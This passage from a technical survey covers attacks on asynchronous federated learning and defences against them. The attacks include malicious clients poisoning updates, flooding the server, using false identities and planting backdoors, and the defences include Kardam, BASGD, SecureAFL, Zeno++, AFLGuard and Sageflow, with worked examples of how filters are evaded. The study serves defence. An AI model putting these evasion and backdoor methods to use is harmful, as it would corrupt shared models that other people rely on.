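In the next experiment, the slowest 20% of clients were malicious and tried two simple attacks, training on mislabelled data and reversing the signs of their updates. Both attacks did more harm in buffered training than in fully asynchronous training. Each fully asynchronous round uses one update, usually from a fast client, while a buffered round also includes updates from slow clients. Slow malicious clients therefore have more influence on buffered training over the same number of rounds.

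Much of that difference may come from measuring the attack's length in rounds. In the paper's main experiments, clients take between one and six units of time per update, and the server empties its buffer every unit. If ten clients run at each speed, the slowest 12 send about 8% of all updates, with or without a buffer. But the attack lasted 50 rounds, which is about 1,200 updates with a buffer and 50 without one. A comparison over the same number of updates would be fairer.

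For the main tests, Pang and colleagues built an attack that keeps malicious models within the range of differences that staleness normally causes. The attacker controlled 20% of the clients and didn't know the honest clients' data or which defence the server used. Some defences check how similar updates are to each other or to a trusted reference, some check how well the resulting models perform on clean data, and others check how confident the models' predictions are. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when all clients had similar data. The third dataset, GTSRB, contains photographs of traffic signs.

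| What the defence checks | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (five defences) | 12.7 to 58.8 | 14.1 to 56.7 | 15.7 to 23.8 |
| Performance (one defence) | 47.8 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| Confidence (one defence) | 48.4 | 35.6 | 14.2 |
| Performance and confidence (one defence) | 28.2 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Without an attack, accuracy was about 89% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST, 77% to 78% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on GTSRB. Most older attacks did far less damage than the new one. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, mislabelled data lowered accuracy by 1.1 points when the server took the median, while the new attack lowered it by 58.8. The main exception was against a similarity test called FLARE, where the new attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.6 points and an older one lowered it by 46.5.

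The attacks often did more harm when clients had different kinds of data, since honest updates then differ even more. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss against a defence that limits the length of updates rose from 12.7 to 78.5 points. An attacker who knew the type of defence could also do more harm. With this knowledge, and with similar data on every client, attacks on Fashion-MNIST caused losses of 38 to 80 points.

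These figures reflect two advantages, disguise and speed. The attacker's clients sent updates as often as the fastest honest clients, so they took part in every round. If the 48 honest clients were spread evenly over the six speeds, they sent about 20 updates per round and the 12 malicious clients sent 12, so 20% of the clients sent about 38% of the updates. If the server also weights updates in inverse proportion to their staleness, as many do, the malicious updates get about half the total weight. Pang and colleagues note that the malicious clients' staleness stays at 1, so the server never reduces their weight.

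In the older attacks, malicious clients ran at their ordinary speeds and missed many rounds, which Pang and colleagues give as one reason those attacks did so little damage. Testing the older attacks at the same high speed as the newer one would show how much of the difference in damage comes from disguise.

The attack did more harm as the researchers raised the maximum staleness from 3 to 6 to 9. They attribute this to greater differences between honest updates, which make malicious ones easier to hide. But speed may also explain part of the increase. If they raised the maximum by slowing some honest clients, as their setup suggests, the malicious share of updates rose too, from about 29% to 44%.

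Pang and colleagues suggest limiting how many malicious clients take part in each round. Since the server doesn't know which clients are malicious, it could pick a random sample of the buffered updates at each level of staleness. They warn that this could significantly reduce accuracy when every client is honest.

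## Filtering updates without trusted data

A server without its own clean data can compare a new update with earlier ones. It can reject an update that differs too much from the last one, wait until several groups of workers have sent updates, or store a vector for each worker and combine these vectors at each step. Each approach stops some attacks but slows training or requires honest workers to behave alike.

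### Comparing each gradient with the last one

Kardam, a method that Damaskinos and colleagues published in 2018, was to their knowledge the first asynchronous SGD method that tolerates malicious workers. It relies on smoothness: if the model moves only a little, an honest gradient should change only a little. When a gradient g arrives, the server computes the ratio

‖g − g_last‖ / ‖x_now − x_before‖

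where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, g_last is the last gradient the server applied, and x_before and x_now are the parameters before and after that step.

Each worker also has its own ratio, which is the change between its last two gradients divided by the change between the two models it used to compute them. The server sorts the n workers' ratios and sets a cut-off between the lowest n − f and the highest f. It rejects any gradient whose ratio is above the cut-off.

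On the loss x²/2, the gradient is x, so every honest worker's own ratio is 1. Suppose α = 0.1 and the last update moved the model from 0.471 to 0.424. A fresh honest gradient of 0.424 has a ratio of 1 and passes. If a malicious worker sends −10 times its gradient, the ratio is 100 and the server rejects it. The slow honest worker from the previous section read the model at 10 and sends a gradient of 10 thirty updates later. That gradient has a ratio of about 200, so it looks more suspicious than the malicious one.

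Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter drops gradients from workers that are much faster or slower than the rest. It also drops honest gradients when all the workers are honest and equally fast, because the cut-off always excludes the top f of n. Malicious workers can make this worse. They send gradients that barely differ from the last one, which gives them very low ratios, and so take up f of the n − f places below the cut-off. That leaves n − 2f places for n − f honest workers:

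(n − 2f)/(n − f) ≤ share of honest gradients that pass ≤ (n − f)/n

With n = 11 and f = 3, the share is between 5/8 = 0.625 and 8/11 = 0.727, so honest workers waste 27% of their gradients if nobody attacks and up to 37.5% if three workers do. Damaskinos and colleagues state in their abstract that the slowdown is less than f/n, or 27% here, but by this calculation that holds only without an attack.

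In a test with ten honest workers and f = 3, Kardam dropped 27.9% or 19.6% of the gradients, depending on how it weighted stale ones. The formula predicts 30%. In later tests by Xie and colleagues, who developed Zeno++, Kardam rejected nearly 99% of honest gradients.

Noise may explain some of this gap. Suppose two honest gradients typically differ by 1.4 because they come from different minibatches, and each update moves the model by 0.1. Dividing the first number by the second gives a ratio of about 14 for a new gradient. A worker's own ratio is lower because the model moves further, perhaps by 0.3 to 1, in the roughly ten updates between its two readings. That gives a ratio between 1.4 and 4.7. The cut-off comes from these lower ratios, so an ordinary honest gradient would fail.

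A higher cut-off lets the attacker change the gradient more, because the largest difference from the last gradient that passes the filter is the cut-off multiplied by the distance the model last moved. If the last gradient had length 1 and moved the model by 0.1, a cut-off of 20 allows a difference of 2, which is enough to reverse the gradient.

### A limit on repeat senders

A malicious worker could still steer the model with a long series of gradients, each only slightly different from the one before. Kardam limits this with a second filter. The server keeps a list of the workers that sent the last 2f accepted gradients. When a new gradient arrives, the server adds its sender to the list and checks whether any f workers together account for more than f of the 2f + 1 entries. If they do, it rejects the gradient.

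Kardam limits how often it accepts updates from any one worker, so at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 consecutive accepted gradients come from honest workers. A malicious gradient is never more than a few small changes away from an honest one, and the convergence proof depends on this. The limit also means that Kardam is not subject to the impossibility theorem, which applies to servers that accept any number of updates in a row from one worker.

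With f = 3, the seven places on the list must all belong to different workers. If one worker held two, that worker and any two others on the list would hold at least four, which is over the limit. No worker can therefore supply more than one in seven accepted gradients. Suppose six honest workers each send ten gradients a second and five others each send one. Together they send 65 a second, but the server can accept at most 35, because every seven accepted gradients must include at least one from the five slower workers. Damaskinos and colleagues concede that the filter may be too harsh for asynchronous training, since it can make workers take turns in a shuffled order.

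Kardam also multiplies each accepted gradient by a weight that falls as its staleness τ rises. On CIFAR-100, with an average staleness of 12, training diverged without such weights. A weight of e^(−0.2τ) worked better than 1/(1 + τ) in that setting, but worse when staleness was much higher, because the exponential reduces old gradients to almost nothing. At τ = 30, the exponential weight is about 0.002, while 1/(1 + τ) is about 0.03. Like other staleness weights, these do little against a fast malicious worker.

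Damaskinos and colleagues prove that the true gradient converges to zero if n > 3f + 1. But their bound on the speed of convergence includes terms that don't shrink with more training, one of which is the total noise in a gradient. Their proof that accepted gradients point in roughly the right direction applies only while the true gradient is larger than the noise.

Damaskinos and colleagues tested Kardam against only one attack, in which three of ten workers sent −10 times their gradient. Kardam rejected every malicious update, but this attack is easy to detect because the updates are so large. The proof also doesn't cover this test, because it requires at least eleven workers when f = 3. The researchers argue that nobody can test every possible attack, so they rely on the proof for security and use experiments mainly to measure Kardam's overhead.

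### Waiting for several groups

A single earlier gradient is a poor standard of comparison. Yang and Li (2023), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, have the server collect several groups of gradients before it changes the model. Their method, BASGD, first appeared in 2020 and works as follows:

1. The server sets up B buffers and assigns each worker to one of them.
2. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the average in its sender's buffer.
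3. Once every buffer holds something, the server combines the B averages with a robust rule, such as the median of each parameter. It then updates the model and empties the buffers.

Each malicious worker can corrupt only the buffer it is assigned to, so f malicious workers can corrupt at most f buffers. The median is safe if most buffers are uncorrupted, so the server needs B ≥ 2f + 1 buffers. With n = 11 workers and f = 3, it needs at least seven. A malicious worker that sends a thousand gradients still corrupts only one buffer, but its gradients outweigh those of any honest workers that share it.

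The server now has to wait again. If it divides 11 workers among seven buffers, at least three workers have a buffer to themselves. If one of those three needs 20 seconds per gradient, the model changes at most once every 20 seconds, as in synchronous training. A malicious worker alone in its buffer could stop training by sending nothing. The server could move another worker into that buffer, most safely just after an update, when all the buffers are empty. With B = 1 the server never waits but has no protection, while with B = n it waits for everyone. Otsuka and colleagues describe BASGD as nearly synchronous and expect it to save less time than ordinary asynchronous SGD.

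Yang and Li prove that BASGD converges at a similar rate to ordinary asynchronous SGD, but with a constant extra error. A small example shows where such an error can come from. Suppose the model is at its minimum, so honest gradients average 0, but noise gives the four clean buffers averages of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Three malicious workers fill the other buffers with huge negative values. The median of all seven is −0.3, so the model moves away from the minimum. If this happens at every step on x²/2, the model settles at x = 0.3, where the honest gradient cancels the bias. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the honest gradient and the bias equally. The error shrinks only if the clean averages move closer together.

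### Filling in for absent workers

SecureAFL (Gao et al., 2026) avoids this wait by estimating what the absent workers would have sent. Each time an update arrives, the server takes the median of that update and its estimates for the other n − 1 workers, then applies the result to the model.

The first step is a smoothness test like Kardam's. The server divides the difference between a worker's new update and its previous one by the distance between the two models that the worker used to compute them. This treats slow workers more fairly. On the loss x²/2, for example, the ratio is 1 however late the update arrives. An update passes if its ratio is no higher than the 80th percentile of all the ratios so far.

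An attacker could raise this cut-off by sending many extreme updates early on, because the history includes the ratios of rejected updates. If malicious workers send 20% of the updates and theirs have the highest ratios, the cut-off falls just above the honest workers' ratios and works well. If they send 40%, half of their updates fall below the 80th percentile and pass.

For every worker that hasn't just sent an update, the server estimates one:

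estimate = last update + H · (current model − model used for the last update)

H describes how the worker's gradient changes as the model moves. On x²/2, H is 1. For the slow worker that sent 10 at x = 10, the estimate at x = 0.42 is 10 + (0.42 − 10) = 0.42, which is the true gradient there. In a real network with d parameters, H would have d² entries, so the server uses L-BFGS, a standard method that approximates the product of H and the model's movement from a few recent changes. Gao and colleagues use the last three.

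Finally, the server takes the median of each parameter over the new update and the n − 1 estimates. If the new update failed the smoothness test, the server uses only the estimates.

The estimates are much less accurate in practice than in this example. On Fashion-MNIST, the average error was 81% of the length of the true update in rounds 200 to 300, and 59% after round 700. An estimate of zero would have an error of 100%. Gao and colleagues note that the error stays bounded, as their proof requires, but the proof also allows a permanent error in the model that grows with the error in the estimates.

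Storing the recent changes takes memory. With 50 workers, the server in these tests used 0.456 GB and took 0.03 seconds per round, compared with 0.02 for ordinary asynchronous SGD. The networks tested had at most a million parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, three stored changes for each of 50 workers would take about 600 GB at four bytes per number.

### Manipulating the estimates

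An attacker can influence the estimates in several ways. The simplest is to send a bad update and let the server reject it. In the published algorithm, each estimate starts from the last update the worker sent, and no step removes rejected updates from the history. The server therefore leaves the bad update out of one median but may include an estimate based on it in the next.

Errors can also carry over between rounds, because the server computes H partly from its earlier estimates. A malicious worker can shape its own H by choosing how its updates change.

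Flooding makes the estimates for honest workers less reliable. Every update that arrives moves the model, so a fast attacker increases the distance between the current model and the one each honest worker last used, and the server has to extrapolate further. Gao and colleagues' tests don't cover this, because the malicious workers in them had no speed advantage.

The median limits all these attacks because each worker counts once, no matter how many updates it sends. A malicious minority can move the result only within the range of the honest values, but errors of 59% may make that range wide.

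An experiment with parts of SecureAFL switched off suggests that the median can't filter out malicious updates on its own. Ten of the 50 workers were malicious and used the Min-Max attack, which makes harmful updates resemble honest ones. A model trained with the full method misclassified 15% of Fashion-MNIST images. Without the smoothness test, the error was 90%, no better than guessing. A median should withstand ten bad values out of 50 if the other 40 are accurate, so inaccurate estimates are a likely cause of the failure. Keeping the smoothness test but removing the estimates gave an error of 87%, and replacing the median with an average gave 35%.

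### How the methods compare under attack

Gao and colleagues tested SecureAFL, Kardam and BASGD on five datasets. Four are for image classification, and the fifth, Udacity, is for predicting a steering angle from driving footage. They made 20% of the workers malicious and tried ten attacks, five of which plant backdoors. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each model misclassified under the five attacks that don't plant backdoors.

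| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Kardam | BASGD | SecureAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 25 | 29 | 23 |
| Mislabelled training data | 37 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Reversed signs | 48 | 33 | 42 | 29 |
| Random noise | 80 | 45 | 81 | 30 |
| Min-Max | 84 | 82 | 88 | 32 |
| Adaptive | 86 | 87 | 89 | 35 |

Kardam helps against crude attacks such as reversed signs, but not against Min-Max or the adaptive attack. BASGD does worse than Kardam in every row, even though Yang and Li reported that BASGD clearly outperformed ordinary asynchronous SGD and earlier defences. Part of the gap may come from how Gao and colleagues measured training. If each of their 30,000 rounds is one arrival, BASGD updated the model far fewer times than the other methods because it had to wait for full buffers. That would also explain its higher error without an attack.

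The ranking also varies between datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images with 200 labels, a random-noise attack raised the error from 63% to 76% with Kardam but only to 64% with BASGD.

In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows how SecureAFL works and tries to push the combined update as far off course as possible. It raised SecureAFL's error from 12% to 18% on Fashion-MNIST and from 43% to 56% on CIFAR-100. On Udacity, it had no measurable effect. Gao and colleagues don't describe the attack as exploiting the stored history, so one that exploits it might do more damage.

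The Tiny-ImageNet result for this attack is weak evidence about SecureAFL's defence, because the attack hardly worked on that dataset. Ordinary asynchronous SGD had an error of 60% with no defence, compared with 62% for SecureAFL. Oddly, BASGD's error on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 63% to 56% under all five backdoor attacks, although the reported variation between runs was at most three points.

SecureAFL did best against backdoors. With it, the planted pattern worked on at most 10% of the test images across the four image datasets. Some backdoors worked every time against both Kardam and BASGD.

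SecureAFL's error on Fashion-MNIST stayed low when the maximum staleness rose from 5 to 50, while Kardam became unreliable above about 20. Even with 40% malicious workers, SecureAFL had the lowest error of the methods tested. The results are promising, but they come from the paper that proposed SecureAFL and from tests on small networks.

### Counting updates instead of workers

In the BASGD example, noise spread the clean averages between −0.3 and 0.3, which let the attacker bias the median. Dahan and Levy reduce this noise by having each worker send a vector averaged over its whole history. After s updates, the noise variance in an honest worker's vector is at most proportional to 1/s, so after 100 updates the typical noise is a tenth of what it was after one. Honest vectors move closer together as training continues, so a malicious vector has to move closer to them to have any influence.

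The 1/s limit is also why the server weights workers by their number of updates. Suppose three workers have sent 50, 30 and 20 updates, and their current values are 1.0, 1.2 and −23. To find the weighted median, the server sorts the values and adds up their weights in that order until the sum passes 50, half the total. The value −23 has a weight of 20, and adding the weight of 1.0 brings the sum to 70, so the weighted median is 1.0.

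The median alone leaves more error than necessary when there are few malicious updates, because it uses only the middle of the data. Dahan and Levy therefore add a second step. Let λ be the largest share of updates that might be malicious. The server selects vectors, starting with those closest to the median, until they make up a share 1 − λ of the total weight, then takes their weighted average. With λ = 0.2, it selects 1.0 and 1.2 and gets (50 × 1.0 + 30 × 1.2)/80 = 1.075.

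For a convex loss, they prove that after T updates from n workers, the loss exceeds the best possible one by at most an amount proportional to:

(1 + μ · √(1 + c))/T + √(1 + c · n)/√T

This leaves out constants for the noise, the shape of the loss and the size of the region searched. Here μ is the largest delay among the workers, averaged over the run, and c measures how much malicious updates can distort the combined vector. Both terms shrink towards zero as T grows, so no permanent error remains. Dahan and Levy say no earlier method for asynchronous training with malicious workers had this guarantee. With the trimming step, c is zero if λ is zero, and the result then matches the best rate for asynchronous training without malicious workers.

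The guarantee weakens as λ approaches one half. For the weighted median alone, c is (1 + λ/(1 − 2λ))², which is about 1.3 at λ = 0.1 and 9 at λ = 0.4. Trimming multiplies c by λ, up to a constant, so it helps most when few updates are malicious.

The proof requires that malicious updates make up less than half of the updates so far at every point in the run. Taken literally, this means that neither of the first two updates can be malicious. The proof also assumes that each worker's longest delay is at most a fixed multiple of its shortest, and that delays don't depend on the data. It doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

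The method also takes more computation and memory. For each update, an honest worker computes two gradients on the same minibatch, one at the new model and one at the old. The server stores one vector per worker, which takes about 200 GB for 50 workers and a billion parameters at four bytes per number.

Dahan and Levy ran experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with small networks and up to 17 workers. They compared versions of their own method but did not test it against Kardam or BASGD. Trimming could improve accuracy under several attacks. The special averaging did about as well as ordinary momentum, while plain SGD was generally worse. Using past gradients therefore seems to matter more in practice than the exact formula.

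### Shrinking repeated updates

To withstand flooding, Otsuka and colleagues propose a method called Throttle. It divides training into rounds, which end when every worker has sent at least one update. A worker's first update in a round has weight 1/n. The next has weight 1/q, then 1/q², and so on, where q is a number above 1 that the owner chooses. However many updates a worker sends in one round, their total weight is at most:

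1/n + 1/(q − 1)

The choice of q limits how much weight a flooding worker can gain. With 25 workers, the first updates have a total weight of 1. If q = 2, a single flooding worker can reach a weight of 1.04, more than all the first updates combined. If q = 26, it can reach only 0.08, but fast honest workers face the same limit. At very large values of q, Throttle becomes synchronous training.

The server also limits how far each worker's first update in a round can be from an average of the previous round's first updates, and it limits the length of later updates. At the end of a round, every worker discards its unfinished gradient and starts again from the same model. This makes the first updates in a round comparable, as in synchronous training, although the server still applies each one on arrival.

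Otsuka and colleagues' guarantee holds however often malicious workers send updates, but it leaves a permanent error. One part of the error comes from flooding and shrinks as q grows. Another part comes from gradient noise, and they say no robust rule that uses only current gradients can avoid it. Removing this part requires momentum or another way of using past gradients, as in Dahan and Levy's method.

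A silent worker could be a greater threat to Throttle than a fast one. If a malicious worker never sends anything, the round never ends, and the weights of the other workers' updates shrink towards zero. The owner would need a time limit after which the server continues without the missing worker. In Otsuka and colleagues' experiments, Throttle was faster and more robust than the existing methods they tested, and it beat ordinary asynchronous SGD even when no workers were malicious.

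### Identity and similar data

All these methods depend on assumptions about how many workers are malicious and how much the honest ones' data differ.

| Method | Limit on malicious workers or updates | Data on honest workers |
|---|---|---|
| Kardam | n > 3f + 1, with f known | Same distribution |
| BASGD with a median | Corrupted buffers must be a minority | Differences add to the error |
| SecureAFL | Fewer than (n − 1)/2 workers, number unknown | May differ, which adds to the error |
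| Dahan and Levy | Less than half of all updates at every point, with the share known for trimming | Same distribution |
| Throttle | Fewer than half of the workers | Same dataset |

These filters also rely on identifying the sender of each update. Kardam must identify repeat senders, BASGD must put each worker's gradients in the right buffer, and SecureAFL needs a separate history for each worker. An attacker who can register many false identities can get around these protections. For instance, with seven buffers, four false identities in different buffers are enough to control the median.

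Dahan and Levy's method is less exposed to this trick because it weights each worker by the number of updates it sends. An attacker who splits 100 updates among ten identities has the same total weight as one who sends all 100 under a single name. But an attacker who can send updates in an honest worker's name could replace that worker's stored vector and take over its weight.

Differences in workers' data make malicious updates easier to hide, even when the server knows every worker, as in Pang and colleagues' tests. Gao and colleagues report that SecureAFL's error stayed low when they made the workers' data very uneven. But a median gives little influence to any worker whose updates are far from the rest, whatever the reason. If one phone in fifty belongs to someone who writes in a rare language, its honest updates may look much like an attack, and the model may never learn that language.

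## Checking updates against trusted data

A server that holds some clean training examples can check whether an update would lower the loss on them, instead of comparing workers with each other. An honest update usually does, even if it comes from a slow worker, while crude sabotage raises the loss. The check depends on how well the examples represent what the model should learn.

### How Zeno++ tests an update

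The most direct check is to apply the update to a copy of the model and measure the loss on trusted data before and after. Xie and colleagues describe such a method, Zeno+, but consider it too slow for practical use. Their main method, Zeno++, estimates the change in loss instead. Let v be the gradient of the loss on a minibatch of trusted data. A small step of −α · g changes that loss by about −α⟨v, g⟩, where ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching components. The inner product is positive if the angle between the two vectors is less than 90°.

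When an update g arrives, the server takes these steps:

1. Stretch or shrink g to the length of v.
2. Accept g if α⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −αε. Otherwise, discard it.
3. If g passes, subtract α · g from the parameters.
4. Recompute v after every k accepted updates, or whenever the server is idle.

The number ρ makes the test stricter, and ε lets through updates that look slightly harmful. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues used α = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1, so an update needed a score of at least −0.01. Suppose the model has two parameters and v = (2, 0):

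| Update as sent | After rescaling | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8), an honest gradient | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.232 | accepted |
| (−60, −80), the same gradient times −10 | (−1.2, −1.6) | −0.248 | rejected |
| (0, 50), at a right angle to v | (0, 2) | −0.008 | accepted |

Rescaling also helps slow workers. On the loss x²/2, the slow worker from the earlier sections sends a gradient of 10 when the current gradient is 0.42. Kardam would reject it, but Zeno++ shrinks it to 0.42 and accepts it.

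Because g and v have the same length after rescaling, the test depends only on the angle θ between them and the length of v:

cos θ ≥ ρ/α − ε/‖v‖²

With the values above, the right-hand side is 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². If v is shorter than about 0.31, this is below −1, so every update passes, even one that points directly away from v. Such an update does little damage because it moves the model by at most 0.031.

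### Why it needs no identities or honest majority

The test uses only g and v. The server keeps no history for each worker, so an attacker gains nothing by using false names. Workers don't vote on updates, so a malicious majority can't outvote the honest workers. Sending harmful updates faster doesn't help an attacker if the server rejects them all.

An attacker whose updates pass still benefits from speed, because the server keeps the same v for k accepted updates. With k = 10, a fast attacker could send (0, 50) ten times in a row and move the second parameter by 2 before the server recomputes v.

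The server also can't make progress without useful updates, so the model may never improve if every worker is malicious. The convergence proof by Xie and colleagues counts only accepted updates, so it doesn't bound how long training takes.

### How an outdated v weakens the guarantee

Workers' delays don't appear in the error bound for Zeno++, but the server's own delay k does. Written in terms of ρ, the bound for non-convex losses says that the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T accepted updates, is at most:

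(V₁/V₂) · [D/(ρT) + C · (α/ρ) · (k²V₁ + V₃ + ε)]

V₁ is the largest possible squared length of a gradient, V₂ is the smallest squared length of v, and V₃ is the average squared difference between the trusted gradient and the true one. D is the starting loss minus the best possible loss, and C is a constant. Each accepted update moves the model by at most α√V₁, so the model can move up to kα√V₁ before v is refreshed. Squaring that distance gives the k² term, so doubling k quadruples the term.

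The second part of the bound is large and doesn't shrink with more training. In the experiments, α/ρ was 50, which, going by the terms in the proof, makes the second part at least 25 times V₁. Since V₁ is already the maximum, the bound then guarantees nothing. A larger ρ would reduce the second part, but once ρ is well above α, the test rejects every update. Xie and colleagues also derive an error that vanishes as T grows, using a learning rate proportional to 1/T, but in a long enough run, the ρ this requires would also make the server reject every update. The evidence for Zeno++ is therefore mainly experimental.

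### Tests on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network with ten workers. They set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images as trusted data and divided the rest randomly among the workers. Each gradient had a random delay, up to a maximum that ranged from 5 to 15 updates.

Without an attack, Zeno++ converged slightly more slowly than ordinary asynchronous SGD. When four workers sent −10 times their gradient, Zeno++ was still only slightly slower than ordinary training without an attack. With eight malicious workers, it slowed further but kept improving, while ordinary asynchronous SGD and Kardam both failed. Kardam's guarantee doesn't cover even four malicious workers out of ten, so its failure under attack was expected, but it was also slower than Zeno++ without an attack.

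The researchers also trained a model on the 2,500 trusted images alone. It performed badly. Zeno++ did much better even under attack, so the workers' data was adding something the server didn't have. Kardam, which rejected nearly 99% of honest gradients, did worse than the model trained on trusted images alone.

Zeno++ rejected about 50% of honest gradients, which is a large loss. Reversing a gradient flips the sign of its inner product with v, so a server that checked only the sign and rejected half of the honest gradients would accept about half of the reversed ones. Yet Xie and colleagues report that Zeno++ stopped most harmful gradients. This is probably because ρ makes the test reject updates at nearly a right angle to v, whether honest or reversed, when v is longer than about 2.2. In a network with many parameters, noisy gradients are often at nearly a right angle to v.

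Zeno++ easily counters this attack, because rescaling removes the factor of 10 and leaves a reversed gradient. Later researchers tried subtler attacks.

### Limiting the distance from the server's gradient

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, use the server's gradient differently. Their server doesn't rescale updates. It accepts g unchanged if:

‖g − v‖ ≤ λ‖v‖

This limits both direction and length. With v = (2, 0) and λ = 1.5, an update must lie within a distance of 3 from v. The server rejects (0, 50), which Zeno++ accepts, but it also rejects the honest gradient (6, 8) for being too long.

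If λ is above 1, some reversed updates pass. With v = (2, 0) and λ = 1.5, for example, the update (−1, 0) points directly away from v but is accepted because its distance from v is exactly the limit of 3. In general, the largest reversed update that passes is −(λ − 1)v. With λ = 1.5, such updates outweigh honest ones of length ‖v‖ once they make up more than two thirds of those accepted. With λ = 1.8, they need only be more than 56%. Fang and colleagues prove a bound on the final error for any number of malicious workers, but it holds only for λ below 1, and their experiments used 1.5 or 1.8. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss and trusted data from the same distribution as the workers' data.

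With 40 workers and only 100 trusted images, a CIFAR-10 model trained with AFLGuard misclassified 26% of test images without an attack, the same as with ordinary asynchronous SGD. When 20% of the workers were malicious and used an attack designed against AFLGuard, the error rose to 36%. Zeno++ had errors of 41% and 82% in the same two tests. AFLGuard was also less sensitive to an outdated v. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it remained accurate when the server waited 200 updates between refreshes, while Zeno++ resisted the adaptive attack only when the wait was at most 80 updates.

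On MNIST, a λ of 0.5 rejected many honest updates, and a λ of 5 let harmful ones through. Fang and colleagues tuned λ on another 200 clean examples from the same distribution as the workers' data. Their server therefore relied on 300 clean examples in total, including the 100 trusted ones.

### Entropy and loss

*Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) tests whole models instead of gradients. Each worker trains its copy of the model for a while and sends it back. The server runs the returned model on a small public dataset and then makes two checks.

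The first is entropy, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. If the model gives label q a probability p_q, the entropy is −Σ p_q · log p_q. It is 0 for a completely certain prediction and 2.3 for one that gives ten labels equal probability. The server discards any model whose average entropy is above a threshold, which was 1 in most tests.

The second is loss. The server averages the remaining models, weighting each in inverse proportion to its loss. If three models have losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, their weights are 48%, 48% and 5%.

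The loss and entropy checks each catch attacks that the other misses. In one attack, malicious workers multiplied their parameters by −0.1, which made their models guess almost at random. Entropy exposed these models but loss didn't, probably because each honest worker had images of only two labels, so its model could be confidently wrong about the other eight. Workers that trained on mislabelled data produced models that were confident but wrong, which loss caught and entropy missed.

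Sageflow isn't fully asynchronous. Its server collects models until a fixed deadline and averages those with the same staleness before combining the groups. The loss check depends on these groups, because a model that arrives alone always gets a weight of 100%, however high its loss. When Park and colleagues applied their checks to one model at a time, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with mislabelled data fell from 85.0% to 48.8%. Even in the full method, the loss check has no effect on a malicious model that is alone in its group.

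### Results from 2026

Gao and colleagues tested all three methods alongside SecureAFL. For these three, they gave the server 100 clean images drawn at random from the workers' data. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each model misclassified when 20% of the workers were malicious. The last row gives the highest success rate among five backdoor attacks.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Zeno++ | AFLGuard | Sageflow |
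|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 25 | 28 |
| Mislabelled training data | 32 | 36 | 48 |
| Reversed signs | 33 | 37 | 58 |
| Random noise | 33 | 37 | 83 |
| Min-Max | 34 | 39 | 85 |
| Adaptive | 32 | 37 | 81 |
| Most successful backdoor | 54 | 32 | 100 |

Zeno++ and AFLGuard did far better than Kardam and BASGD against the stronger attacks, and Zeno++ beat SecureAFL's 35% against the adaptive attack. Sageflow often did no better than no defence. Gao and colleagues class Sageflow as a method that handles single updates, and if they ran it that way, its loss check had no effect.

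In Gao and colleagues' tests, Zeno++ has lower error than AFLGuard in every test without a backdoor, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found. The trusted data may explain the difference, because Gao and colleagues used a representative sample, while half of the trusted images in Fang and colleagues' tests had the same label.

Neither method was reliable on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, AFLGuard's error under the Min-Max attack was 92%, compared with 63% for Zeno++. On the Udacity steering task, Zeno++ diverged under three of the four attacks.

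### When trusted data differs from the workers' data

Fang and colleagues measured the effect of unrepresentative trusted data directly. They trained on MNIST without any attack and varied the share of trusted images that showed one particular digit. These are the percentages of test images that the models misclassified:

| Trusted images showing one digit | Zeno++ | AFLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 5 | 5 |
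| 50% | 8 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 |
| 80% | 55 | 6 |
| 100% | 88 | 11 |

When all the trusted images show the same digit, v points towards a model that always answers with that digit. Honest updates that teach the other nine digits look harmful, so Zeno++ rejects them. AFLGuard performs surprisingly well, perhaps partly because its threshold is loose. With λ = 1.5, any update less than half as long as v passes, whatever its direction, so AFLGuard partly acts as a limit on length. This also lets small malicious updates through.

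Differences between the workers' data cause similar problems. In Gao and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, the errors of Zeno++ and AFLGuard rose sharply when each worker's data consisted mostly of a few labels, even under simple attacks. If a phone's owner writes in a rare language, checking its updates against trusted data might work no better than using a median, unless the trusted data includes that language.

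Researchers disagree about how easily a server can get suitable data. Fang and colleagues consider it affordable, and suggest that Google could collect examples from its employees for a phone keyboard that learns to predict words. Gao and colleagues reply that a trusted dataset that closely matches the workers' data is rarely available. Cox and colleagues add that holding such data is a privacy problem. Xie and colleagues propose having a group of trusted workers send data with added noise, but a malicious worker in that group could corrupt the test.

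The amount of data needed is less of an obstacle. Park and colleagues found that public data equal to 1% of the training set, or 600 images, was enough for Sageflow on Fashion-MNIST. Sageflow became less robust with 0.03%, or 18 images.

### Behaviour that the trusted data doesn't reveal

The trusted loss measures only what the model does on the trusted inputs. Suppose that in the two-parameter example, the first parameter affects ordinary images, and the second affects only images with a small pattern chosen by the attacker. No trusted image contains the pattern, so the second component of v is always 0. The attacker can send (1, 1.73), which combines a useful step with a backdoor. Its score under Zeno++ is 0.192, well above the threshold. Refreshing v more often or collecting more ordinary images wouldn't help.

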